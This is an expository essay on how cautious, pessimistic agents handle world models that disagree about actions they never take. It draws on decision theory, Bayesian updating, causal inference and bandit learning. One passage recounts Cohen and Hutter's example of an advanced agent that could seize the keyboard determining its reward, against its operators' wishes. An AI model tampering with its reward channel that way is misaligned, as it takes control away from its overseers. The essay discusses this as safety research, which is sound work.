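# Persistent model disagreement about actions a cautious agent never takes

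## What does a cautious agent do when its models disagree?

An agent often has to act before it knows how its world works. It may hold several hypotheses that agree about every familiar action but disagree about an unfamiliar one. A doctor, for instance, may have two theories of a new drug that both fit everything she has seen with the old drug. A cautious agent responds by keeping to the familiar action or letting someone else choose. This makes sense when the unfamiliar action could be ruinous. But an agent that never takes an action never sees its effects, so its uncertainty and caution may last much longer than the facts warrant.

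### Models, policies and evidence

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The *history* is the record of all steps so far. A *policy* is a rule that uses the history to choose an action or assign a probability to each action. A *world model* is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history and action. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) let a model's predictions depend on the entire history, so an action that was once safe may later become dangerous. They also do not assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake.

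The agent starts with a *prior*, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for each model $\nu$, and the weights sum to 1. After a history $h_{<t}$ of actions $a_k$, observations $o_k$ and rewards $r_k$ it has a *posterior*:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what the agent then saw, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The ratio of two models' weights, called their *posterior odds*, shifts toward one model only when that model gave a higher probability to what happened. Each update uses an observation that followed an action somebody took. When the agent follows its own policy throughout, these observations are *on-policy data*.

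A cautious agent cannot take every model into account, because for any action, a rich enough collection contains a model that predicts disaster. To set a cutoff, Cohen and Hutter rank the models by posterior weight and admit them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, such as 0.95. These models form the *plausible set*. An action is *risky* if at least one model in that set predicts that it is harmful and another predicts that it is good.

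When facing a risky action, the agent can take a *default action* that it knows well or let a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy, choose on its behalf. Both count as *deference* if the agent does them because the plausible models disagree. Rohin Shah, commenting on michaelcohen's (2020) forum summary of the paper, mentions both handing the decision to a human and running a handcoded baseline policy that is known to be safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) likens the mentor arrangement to active learning, because the agent asks for help, and to imitation learning, because it tries to follow the mentor.

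### A running example

Suppose that at every step an agent chooses between a default action and a risky one. It has two models, a benign one with weight 0.9 and a harmful one with weight 0.1. The default gives a reward of 0.6, as both models predict. For the risky action, the benign model predicts a reward of 1 and the harmful model predicts 0. Rewards are deterministic, so the agent would learn which model is right by trying the risky action once.

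In the recoverable version of the example, a bad trial makes the agent lose one step's reward, after which it can return to the default. In the irreversible version, a bad trial leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever, whatever it does next.

The irreversible version is related to a well-known result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which constructs a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent whose models cover every computable environment. The prior gives very high probability to a world in which any departure from some chosen policy leads to "hell", meaning reward 0 for ever. AIXI then conforms to the chosen policy, however arbitrary it is. AIXI maximises expected reward and has no special aversion to uncertainty, so it conforms only because the prior gives that world so much weight.

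In the running example, an agent that maximises expected value gives the benign model weight 0.9 and the bad model weight 0.1. It tries the risky action because the expected value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, compared with 0.6 for the default. It would do the same at any weight above 0.6 on the benign model, so one would have to change its beliefs to keep it at the default. A cautious agent can hold the same beliefs and stay at the default because it follows a different rule.

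### The worst-case rule

The best-known cautious rule comes from economics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the two colours within each urn, yet they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for black in urn B can explain this, because indifference between the colours implies a probability of one half for each, the same as in urn A. Economists call the preference for urn A *ambiguity aversion*.

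Gilboa and Schmeidler explain it by supposing that people know too little about urn B to form one prior. They consider a set of priors instead, and they value each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the set runs all the way from "no black balls" to "no red balls", a bet on either colour in urn B is worth $0 in the worst case, and a bet on urn A is worth $50 (counting utility in dollars). For a set $C$ of priors, an option $f$ and a utility function $u$, the rule is to choose the $f$ that maximises

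$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

This is the *worst-case rule*, or maxmin. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if following this rule. One of the less usual axioms is that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either, since mixing hedges the uncertainty. Another is that mixing both options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one is preferred.

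In the running example, the plausible set takes the place of $C$. If $\beta$ is below 0.9, the set contains only the benign model, and even a worst-case agent tries the risky action. If $\beta$ is 0.95, the set also contains the harmful model, and the rest of the example assumes that it does. Over one step, the agent then compares 0 for the risky action with 0.6 for the default, and stays with the default.

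Would the agent accept a single trial if it could go back afterwards? To value a whole policy, we multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just under 1, and add up the results. We then multiply the total by $1-\gamma$, so that a steady reward of 0.6 has value 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Value if benign | Value if harmful | Expected value | Worst case |
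|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 1 × 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Try once and return if it pays 0 (recoverable) | 1 | 0.594 | 0.959 | 0.594 |
| Try once (irreversible) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the middle row, the agent could lose 0.006 or gain 0.4, and it thinks the gain is nine times as likely as the loss, but it still refuses under the worst-case rule. Making the agent more patient narrows the gap between $0.6\gamma$ and 0.6 but never closes it.

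Critics have often called it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case alone. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, accept that the rule is extreme if the set contains every prior that the hard evidence allows, but note that an agent may apply the same rule to a smaller set. This makes the rule less extreme, but the agent then needs a way to choose the set. In the running example, the agent's choice depends on whether the set includes a model with weight 0.1.

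### The unanimity rule

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, also begins with a set of probability distributions but does not look for the worst one. On his account, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Many pairs of options then have no ranking, and choice between them would be arbitrary. So Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, that the person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Applied to world models, this *unanimity rule* lets the agent leave the default only if the change has the higher expected value under every plausible model. It does not under the harmful model, so this agent also stays with the default.

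Bewley argues that such behaviour is rational, but not that rationality requires it: "Inertia is an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality". An agent with the same incomplete preferences could take the risky action without making a mistake by its own standards. This justifies caution less strongly than the worst-case rule does, because under that rule the default is strictly better.

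In the running example, the two rules always agree because the default is a sure thing. The lowest value of the risky action exceeds 0.6 exactly when all its values do. Gilboa and colleagues make this link an axiom called Caution, which says that an agent takes the sure option unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every prior. If anything unanimously preferred is also preferred in the worst case, Caution implies that both rules use the same set of priors.

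When the default's value is also uncertain, the worst-case and unanimity rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the default has a value of 0.6 under the benign model and 0.1 under the harmful one, while an alternative has values of 0.5 and 0.2. A worst-case agent switches because the alternative's lowest value is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the default. A unanimity agent stays because the default is better under the benign model. Bewley's example is insurance, which worst-case agents are very likely to buy and his agents may refuse.

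The unanimity rule also depends on what the agent is already doing, and it protects the agent only if somebody has chosen that default well. If the risky action had been the default in the running example, the benign model would have vetoed a switch to the safe action, worth 0.6, and the agent would have kept taking the risk.

### The suspected loop

Given how evidence arrives, either rule seems to lead to a loop. The plausible models disagree about the risky action, so the agent defers, takes the default, and observes only rewards of 0.6. Both models predicted 0.6, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 and the agent faces the same decision at the next step.

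Economists have described the same pattern. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and model uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia Vioglio and colleagues (2015) consider players who dislike unknown probabilities and face a stationary environment. A player who keeps to one strategy eventually learns the distribution of its payoffs, but remains uncertain about the payoffs of untested strategies and so finds them unattractive. This produces what Battigalli and colleagues call a kind of "status quo bias". Their result describes equilibria, the states in which behaviour can settle, and does not establish whether a particular learner will reach one.

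Cohen and Hutter give an informal example from AI in which the loop is desirable. An advanced agent may have one model on which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another on which its reward is whatever number is typed at a certain keyboard. Ordinary experience may fit both. A plain Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to test them. A sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the keyboard alone because, on the first model, seizing it would displease the operators and yield little reward. Cohen and Hutter offer this example as motivation and do not claim to have settled the matter.

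No step in the loop is certain. Disagreement leads to deference only under some decision rules, and an expected-value agent with the same beliefs takes the risky action. Deference may still yield data if the mentor takes that action. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) relies on the mentor for this kind of exploration. Its pessimistic agent never starts exploring by itself, and only a mentor can trigger simple unprecedented events. The disagreement may also shrink without a trial if the two models make different predictions about something the agent does see. The running example rules this out by making the models agree about the default, but real models may not agree there.

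### Disagreement, avoidance and the rate of deference

An agent that now hardly ever asks for help may still not have worked out which actions are safe, because how often it asks and how much it knows about safety can change independently.

Plausible models *disagree about an action* when their predictions about it differ. In the running example, one predicts a reward of 1 and another predicts 0. An agent *avoids* an action when it does not take it. An expected-value agent can take an action that its models disagree about, and an agent whose models all predict harm avoids the action even though they agree. The *rate of deference* is the share of all steps at which the agent falls back on its default or its mentor, and it depends on every decision the agent faces.

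Suppose the agent meets a hundred kinds of decision equally often, including the one in the running example, and its models at first disagree in all hundred. It comes to understand ninety-nine of them by watching its mentor. Its rate of deference falls from 100% to 1%, but its models disagree about the risky action as much as before, and it still never takes that action. The rate can even fall to zero if the agent stops asking and picks something else whenever the risky action is available. Cohen and Hutter prove a similar result for their agent. Its probability of asking the mentor tends to 0, yet with enough pessimism it probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

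## Why can an agent's own data not settle what untaken actions would do?

In the running example, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however long the agent keeps to the default. More generally, if two models make the same predictions about every action the agent takes, the odds between them never change from their prior value, as a few lines of algebra show.

### The policy cancels out

Suppose an agent follows a policy $\pi$ in a world that behaves as the model $\nu$ predicts. Cohen and Hutter write the probability of a history as a product in which choices and responses alternate:

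$$P^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The first term in each step is the probability that the policy chose the action $a_k$. The second is the probability that the world then responded with the observation $o_k$ and the reward $r_k$. To compare a benign model $\nu_b$ with a harmful model $\nu_h$, we divide one product by the other and multiply by the prior odds. The policy terms are the same above and below the line, so they cancel:

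$$\frac{w(\nu_b \mid h_{<t})}{w(\nu_h \mid h_{<t})} = \frac{w(\nu_b)}{w(\nu_h)}\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\frac{\nu_b(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\nu_h(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}$$

Only the responses remain, so if both models gave every response the same probability, each factor equals 1. Such models are *observationally equivalent* under the agent's policy. In the running example, the odds after 1,000 default steps are still $9 \times 1^{1000} = 9$. The same holds when responses are noisy. If the default gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and both models predicted this, each factor would be 0.6/0.6 or 0.4/0.4, both of which equal 1.

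The ratio between the benign and harmful models' weights stays constant, though the weights can change. If a third model makes wrong predictions about the default and loses its weight, the other two weights grow by the same factor.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* uses the same fact in its proof about the dogmatic prior. As long as the agent conforms, the world that contains hell makes exactly the same predictions as another model, so the agent never sees evidence against it. The designer can pick a small number $\varepsilon$, and that world's share of the posterior stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

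The policy terms cancel only if the probability of a choice does not depend on which model is true. This holds for the agent's own policy, which depends only on the history. It may not hold for a mentor who knows more than the agent, because the mentor's avoidance of an action could be evidence that the action is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's agent does not draw this inference, because it keeps separate posteriors over world models and over the mentor's possible policies, and uses the mentor's choices as evidence only about the policies.

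### What the agent does learn

A Bayesian agent still learns a great deal about the path it is on. The classic result is the merging of opinions, which Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962. Let $P$ be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences and $Q$ a forecaster's distribution. After the data so far, the distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event:

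$$d(P,Q \mid h_{<t}) = \sup_{E}\,\bigl|P(E \mid h_{<t}) - Q(E \mid h_{<t})\bigr|$$

If $Q$ gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under $P$, this distance tends to 0 with $P$-probability 1. A Bayesian agent meets this condition when the true world is among its models, because its forecast is a weighted average of the models' forecasts. It therefore gives every event at least the event's true probability times the true model's prior weight. Each single model then either merges with the truth or has its weight tend to 0, and Cohen and Hutter extend this result to all the models in the plausible set at once.

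The sequences are histories of actions, observations and rewards, and their distribution $P^{\pi}_{\nu}$ depends on the policy as well as on the world. Merging therefore concerns what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does. In the running example, the benign and harmful models give the same distribution over the future of an agent that always takes the default, so the distance between them is 0 from the first step. Under a policy that takes the risky action next, the distance is 1, the largest possible, and it is still 1 after 1,000 default steps. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes the same limitation in AIXI, which learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions that it does not take.

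Cohen and Hutter give a sufficient condition for convergence to extend to another policy. For some fixed $c > 0$, the agent must, from the time in question onwards, take each action with at least $c$ times the probability that the other policy gives it. A lasting 1% chance of the risky action would meet this condition for the policy "always take the risky action", with $c = 0.01$. An agent that never takes the risky action fails it for every $c$, and so does one whose chance of taking it shrinks towards 0, for instance as $1/t$. But the condition is not necessary, because the second agent could still learn the truth. In the running example it needs only one trial, and with independent chances of $1/t$ it will almost surely make one.

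An agent can also change its beliefs about something it has not tried if its models link that thing to something it has tried. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built a grid in which a Bayesian agent looks for one hidden reward dispenser. As the agent explores, it assigns less probability to the tiles it has visited and more to those it hasn't, because every model assumes that there is exactly one dispenser. If the models instead treated each tile independently, the agent would learn nothing about the other tiles from finding the dispenser. The agent's inferences about unvisited tiles therefore depend partly on its data and partly on the assumption that links the tiles.

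### Actions nobody tried and actions tried for hidden reasons

Data can fail to reveal an action's effects in two ways. If nobody takes the action, the data contain no outcomes for it, which statisticians call a lack of *support*. The data can also be *confounded*, meaning that people take the action, perhaps often, but for reasons that also affect the outcome and that the learner cannot see.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of confounding. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms everyone else. Only resistant patients have high blood pressure, and most of them do. Physicians usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure. The survival rate is 74% among treated patients and 32% among untreated patients, so the drug appears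 to work well. Yet if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The treated patients do well mainly because physicians choose resistant patients.

A learner who can see the blood pressure readings can correct for this. In the example, every treated patient with high blood pressure survives, as do about 1.6% of treated patients without it. Weighting these rates by the groups' population shares, 23.75% and 76.25%, gives the correct survival rate of 25%. Without the readings, the learner still has plenty of data about the drug, but more data of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong answer.

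An agent's data on its own actions aren't confounded, because the agent chose each action based on the history, perhaps with the help of a random number, and it can see the whole history. Given that history, its choice of action gives no further information about the world, so its data on the actions it takes are as good as data from an experiment. But it has no data on actions it never takes. To estimate the probability of harm from a risky action it has never taken, it would have to divide the number of harmful trials by the number of trials, which is 0/0.

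Confounding can return when the agent learns from a mentor. Suppose a mentor crosses a frozen lake only on days when a neighbour has told her that the ice is thick. An agent that watches her but can't hear the neighbour sees many safe crossings, and may conclude that the lake is safe every day. The crossings supply the support that was missing, but they make the agent's estimate too optimistic. For a cautious agent, this confounding is arguably more dangerous than missing support, because its models no longer disagree about crossing even though the lake is still unsafe on some days.

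### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, sorts causal questions into three layers, which Bareinboim and colleagues describe as seeing, doing and imagining. The first layer is about association, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. The second is about intervention, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third is about counterfactuals, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin I took.

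All three layers come from a *structural causal model*. It consists of observed variables, hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from the background and other observed variables. An intervention, written $do(x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other functions unchanged. An *interventional prediction* is a claim about $P(y \mid do(x))$. A *counterfactual prediction* is a claim about what the outcome would have been on a particular occasion if a different action had been taken, with the background variables as they were. Higher layers determine the lower ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that counterfactuals determine interventional facts, and that mere observation is an intervention that changes nothing.

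Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem concerns the other direction, from lower layers to higher ones. A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one, relative to a true model, if every structural causal model that agrees with the true one on the whole lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer. Anyone who knew all the facts of the lower layer could then work out the higher layer. The theorem covers models without causal loops over a finite set of observed variables, each with finitely many values. It treats models as the same if they agree on all three layers, and represents each resulting class as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points at which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have probability 0 of having a collapse.

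The theorem has exceptions, although they have measure zero. For example, if $X$ is a coin flip and $Y$ always copies $X$, experiments fix every counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. It rules out answering higher-layer questions from lower-layer data alone in the typical case, but much of their work shows how such data can answer them when combined with partial knowledge of the causal structure.

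The cautious agent gathers second-layer data, because it acts and knows why, but only about the actions it takes. In the running example, the agent always takes the default and always receives 0.6 under both models, so the models agree completely at the first layer. At the second layer, they disagree about $do(\text{risky action})$. One trial would end the disagreement, so the agent lacks the answer because it never takes the risky action, not because of hidden causes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calls untaken actions "counterfactual" in this second-layer sense, which concerns what they would bring if the agent took them.

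### Two models that no series of choices can separate

Third-layer questions can stay open even for an agent that tries every action. Suppose actions A and B each succeed half the time, and the agent can choose only one of them on each occasion. A and B succeed on the same occasions in one model and on opposite occasions in another.

| Model | Both would succeed | Only A would | Only B would | Neither would |
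|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same occasions | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Opposite occasions | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose that occasions are independent and that the agent can't tell in advance what kind of occasion it faces. Both models then assign success a probability of one half, whichever action the agent chooses. After $n$ choices, in any order and by any policy, both models assign the observed results a probability of $(1/2)^n$. The posterior odds therefore stay the same, even if the agent has tried both actions many times.

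Now A fails, and the agent asks whether B would have worked. The probability that it would have is 0 under the same-occasions model and 1 under the opposite-occasions model. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a patient takes a treatment and dies. Without the treatment, the patient would still have died under one model but would have survived under the other. Under both models, half of treated patients and half of untreated patients survive, so a randomised trial of any size could not distinguish the models.

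The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* makes the same distinction. Randomised trials can estimate interventional probabilities, but counterfactual probabilities require a structural model or at least some of its properties. With a full model, the calculation is routine. In the blood pressure example, Bareinboim and colleagues calculate that only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. This number depends on the functions in their model, and different functions could match every trial but give a different number.

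Does this uncertainty matter for choosing what to do? Often it does not. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the payoffs that the two actions would bring on a given occasion. Expectations add up however the two payoffs are related, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_A - Y_B] = \mathbb{E}[Y_A] - \mathbb{E}[Y_B]$$

The right-hand side contains only the average result of each action taken separately, which experiments can measure. If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, A has the higher expected payoff regardless of how often both would succeed in the same case. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) uses a similar distinction to sort causal questions, from those about a single potential outcome to those about several outcomes jointly.

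The matching does matter to an agent that cares whether it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, measure this kind of harm by counting the occasions when a baseline decision would have done better than the chosen one. For two actions that each succeed half the time, their bounds on harm run from 0 to one half, and the two models in the table give the lowest and highest values.

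What an agent is cautious about therefore affects whether experience can ever help it. Suppose the default succeeds 50% of the time and a new action succeeds 60% of the time. The new action fails 40% of the time, and for all the agent can tell, the default would have worked every time the new action failed. A worst-case agent that counts only failures the default would have avoided stays with the default even after a million trials of both actions. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to expected payoff would switch once the trials had established the two averages. The rest of the argument about the loop concerns agents of the second kind, whose uncertainty trials could resolve.

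### What competence and behaviour imply about a world model

Some recent theorems seem to point the other way, since they show that a capable agent must have an accurate world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of up to $n$ steps to complete in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that its choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, that is, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error satisfies

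$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$) with 51-step goals gives an error of at most 0.1. If the agent achieves a quarter of the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.2.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Both require taking a certain action in a certain state many times. The first goal is met if the action leads to a particular next state at most $k$ times, and the second if it leads there more than $k$ times. The agent must choose a goal with its first move. An observer can raise $k$ until the agent's choice changes, then use that value to estimate how often the action leads to that next state.

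A competent agent need not know what a risky action does if caution keeps it from ever taking that action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) explains that an agent achieves the theorem's goals only if it takes the action in question $n$ times. An agent that always refuses the risky action never achieves them, so its $\delta$ is 1 and the bound has a zero in the denominator. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at these goals, and an agent that avoids the action is not.

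The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and fully observed, that its probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent can get from every state to every other. The last condition rules out the irreversible version of the running example, in which a bad trial traps the agent at a reward of 0. The theorem also requires goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

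The theorem also does not show how the agent got its knowledge. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even though each agent failed completely at some goals. But the training data came from a random policy, which tries every action, so it covered the actions that are missing from a cautious agent's data. They also mention an agent that must succeed without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure is fatal. It too would need an accurate model, but it could not have got one by trying the fatal action.

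Cifuentes shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. He also drops two of the assumptions, so his version covers partially observed environments and agents that choose at random, although for random agents it requires $\delta$ to be below one half. A capable agent therefore can't avoid learning about its world by choosing at random, but the goals in his proof for random agents still require the agent to take the action repeatedly.

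Bellot and colleagues ask what an outsider can infer from an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility under its own model, and that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision it could make in the environment where the outsider watches it. They also assume that every outcome has positive probability in the data, which excludes an agent that always makes the same choice. A cautious agent that never tries the risky action violates the positive-probability assumption, and may well violate the assumption of correct predictions too.

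Even with these generous assumptions, an outsider may not be able to predict the agent's next decision from its behaviour. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and it could hold either of two models that match everything seen so far. Then patients start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment now works for one in five patients and the second for four in five. Under the other, the first works for four in five and the second for two in five. Which treatment the AI chooses therefore depends on which model it holds, and the outsider has no way to know that.

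If an agent only ever takes the default, an outsider knows even less. In the running example, a worst-case agent that is 90% sure the risky action is good and an expected-value agent that is only 50% sure both take the default at every step. Someone who watched either of them for 1,000 steps could not tell whether it avoided the action because of its beliefs or because of how it weighed its doubts.

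## When does not trying an action become permanent?

As long as an agent keeps to its default, the relative odds it assigns to the benign and harmful models don't change. Avoidance becomes permanent only if the agent's decision rule also keeps selecting the default at those odds. Otherwise the agent might still take the risky action, perhaps at random. The worst-case rule can make avoidance permanent, but so can maximising expected value, with no special aversion to uncertainty.

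### Conditions for permanent avoidance

Avoidance becomes permanent if the following conditions hold:

- The agent's choice depends only on its current beliefs.
- The default action teaches the agent nothing about the risky one.
- Nothing else changes, such as the rewards, the available actions or what the agent hears from outside.

An agent that takes the default today will have the same beliefs and face the same choice tomorrow, so it will take the default again, and every day after that. Mathematicians call such a state *absorbing* because a process that enters it never leaves. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) uses this argument to prove that a certain optimal decision-maker stays prudent forever once it turns prudent.

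If any of the conditions fails, the agent may eventually try the risky action or learn which model is true. An agent that takes the action at random once in a thousand steps will almost surely try it eventually. If the default gives slightly different results under the two models, the odds will shift towards the true model. If the default's reward falls far enough, the risky action may start to seem worth trying. A fixed deadline, however, gives the agent less and less reason to experiment, because less time remains to use what it learns.

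These conditions are sufficient for permanent avoidance but not necessary. An agent whose default is informative may also avoid the risky action forever, for instance because the evidence consistently suggests that the action is harmful.

### How much doubt does it take?

In the running example, an expected-value agent gives the benign model a weight of 0.9 and tries the risky action immediately. To find when it would refuse, let $p$ be the weight on the benign model and $\gamma$ the discount factor. As before, we scale values so that a steady reward of 0.6 has a value of 0.6.

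In the recoverable version, one trial reveals the truth. If the benign model is right, the agent gets 1 from then on, worth 1 in total. If the harmful model is right, it gets 0 for one step and then returns to the default, worth $0.6\gamma$. Trying is at least as good as never trying when

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0.6\gamma \;\ge\; 0.6, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \;\ge\; \frac{0.6(1-\gamma)}{1-0.6\gamma}$$

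The agent gains nothing by postponing the trial. If the trial is worth more than 0.6, waiting only delays the benefit, and if it is worth less than 0.6, it will still be worth less than 0.6 tomorrow.

In the irreversible version, a bad trial leaves the agent with 0 forever, so trying is worth $p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0 = p$. The agent tries only if $p \ge 0.6$, whatever its discount factor. The table also includes a mixed case, in which a bad trial has a 10% chance of trapping the agent permanently and otherwise lets it return.

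| Discount factor | Least weight on the benign model: recoverable | 10% chance of a trap | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.452 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.130 | 0.222 | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.141 | 0.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0015 | 0.131 | 0.6 |

Patience helps in the recoverable version because the gain lasts longer than the loss. The agent gains 0.4 at every later step if the action is good, but loses 0.6 only once if it is bad, which is just $0.6(1-\gamma)$ on the same scale. A more patient agent therefore gives the loss less weight relative to the gain. In the irreversible version, the loss lasts as long as the gain, so patience increases both equally and $\gamma$ cancels. The agent still learns from the trial which model is right, but it can't use the information if it is trapped.

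In the mixed case, a small chance of a trap keeps the threshold from falling below 0.130, however patient the agent is. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the one-step loss becomes negligible, but the 10% chance of losing everything does not.

In the recoverable version, an agent with $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ never tries the risky action, because its $p$ is below the threshold of 0.130. It takes the default at every step and learns nothing. If the benign model is true, it forgoes a reward of 0.4 at every step. Its choice is still rational by its own standards, because it expects a trial to gain $0.1\times0.4 = 0.04$ and to lose $0.9\times0.06 = 0.054$. An agent with the same beliefs and a discount factor of 0.99 would try the action immediately.

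An expected-value agent that gives the benign model any weight would try a recoverable action if it were patient enough, but a worst-case agent would not try it however patient it was.

### Bad luck and incomplete learning

In the running example, a single trial is conclusive, so the agent either never tries the risky action or learns the truth. Real trials are usually noisy, so an agent can start out willing to experiment, have some bad luck, and give up on the better action.

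Economists have studied this since the 1970s with the *two-armed bandit*, an imaginary slot machine with two arms that pay out at unknown rates. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies it to a shop that does not know how many customers will buy at each price. Each price is an arm, and the shop learns about a price by charging it. A shop that maximises its expected discounted profit will experiment for a while and then settle on one price, which may be the wrong one.

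Suppose the shop's beliefs about the two prices are independent. An unlucky run of refusals at the better price makes the shop switch to the other. From then on, its estimate for the abandoned price stays fixed while its estimate for the current price keeps changing. The shop will go back if the current price starts doing worse than the old estimate, but if it keeps doing better, the shop never finds out that the old estimate was too low.

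Giving the shop more prices to choose from does not remove the problem. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) credits McLennan with showing that learning can remain incomplete even when the seller can charge any price in a range. This could happen if two possible demand curves cross. At the price where they cross, both predict the same sales, so a seller who thinks that price is best gets no evidence about which curve is right.

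Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied the more general problem of controlling a random process with unknown parameters. A Bayesian agent's beliefs must converge, because the weight it gives a model today equals its expectation of tomorrow's weight, and a bounded quantity with this property converges. But whether the beliefs converge to the truth depends on whether the agent's best action, given those beliefs, keeps producing evidence. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) gives conditions for one risky arm with noisy payoffs under which the agent is never certain after a finite time, and learns the truth in the limit if and only if it spends infinite time on that arm.

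Later work extended Rothschild's result to more arms and other kinds of reward. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) attributes a general proof for discounted bandits to Brezzi and Lai (2000), but notes that people often overlook the restriction to discounted bandits. Kelly (1981) proved that without discounting, the corresponding rule leads to complete learning. This fits the recoverable column of the table, where the threshold tends to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1 but stays above 0 for any agent that discounts.

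The optimal policy can accept incomplete learning because it aims to do best on average over all the worlds the agent considers possible. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* points out that a seller may face only one of those worlds, and may care more about profit there than about an average over worlds that never occurred. Such a seller could choose a policy that always learns the true demand, although this policy would do worse on average under the seller's own prior.

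### Once prudent, forever

De Lara studies a simpler bandit in which one arm is completely safe, which closely resembles the cautious agent's problem. A man returning to camp sees the grass moving. He can cross it and perhaps meet a snake, or take a long detour. A bite is painful but not lethal, so he can always change his mind afterwards. He does not know how likely a snake is, and only by crossing does he learn whether there was one that time.

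The best strategy uses the *Gittins index* of crossing, which the man can calculate from his beliefs, payoffs and discount factor. The index is the sure payoff per step that he would find exactly as attractive as the option to cross, including the value of what he would learn by crossing. He should cross while the index is above the payoff of the detour. He therefore crosses forever, never crosses, or crosses for a while and then takes the detour for the rest of his life. A crossing without a snake never lowers the index, so only a bite can make him stop.

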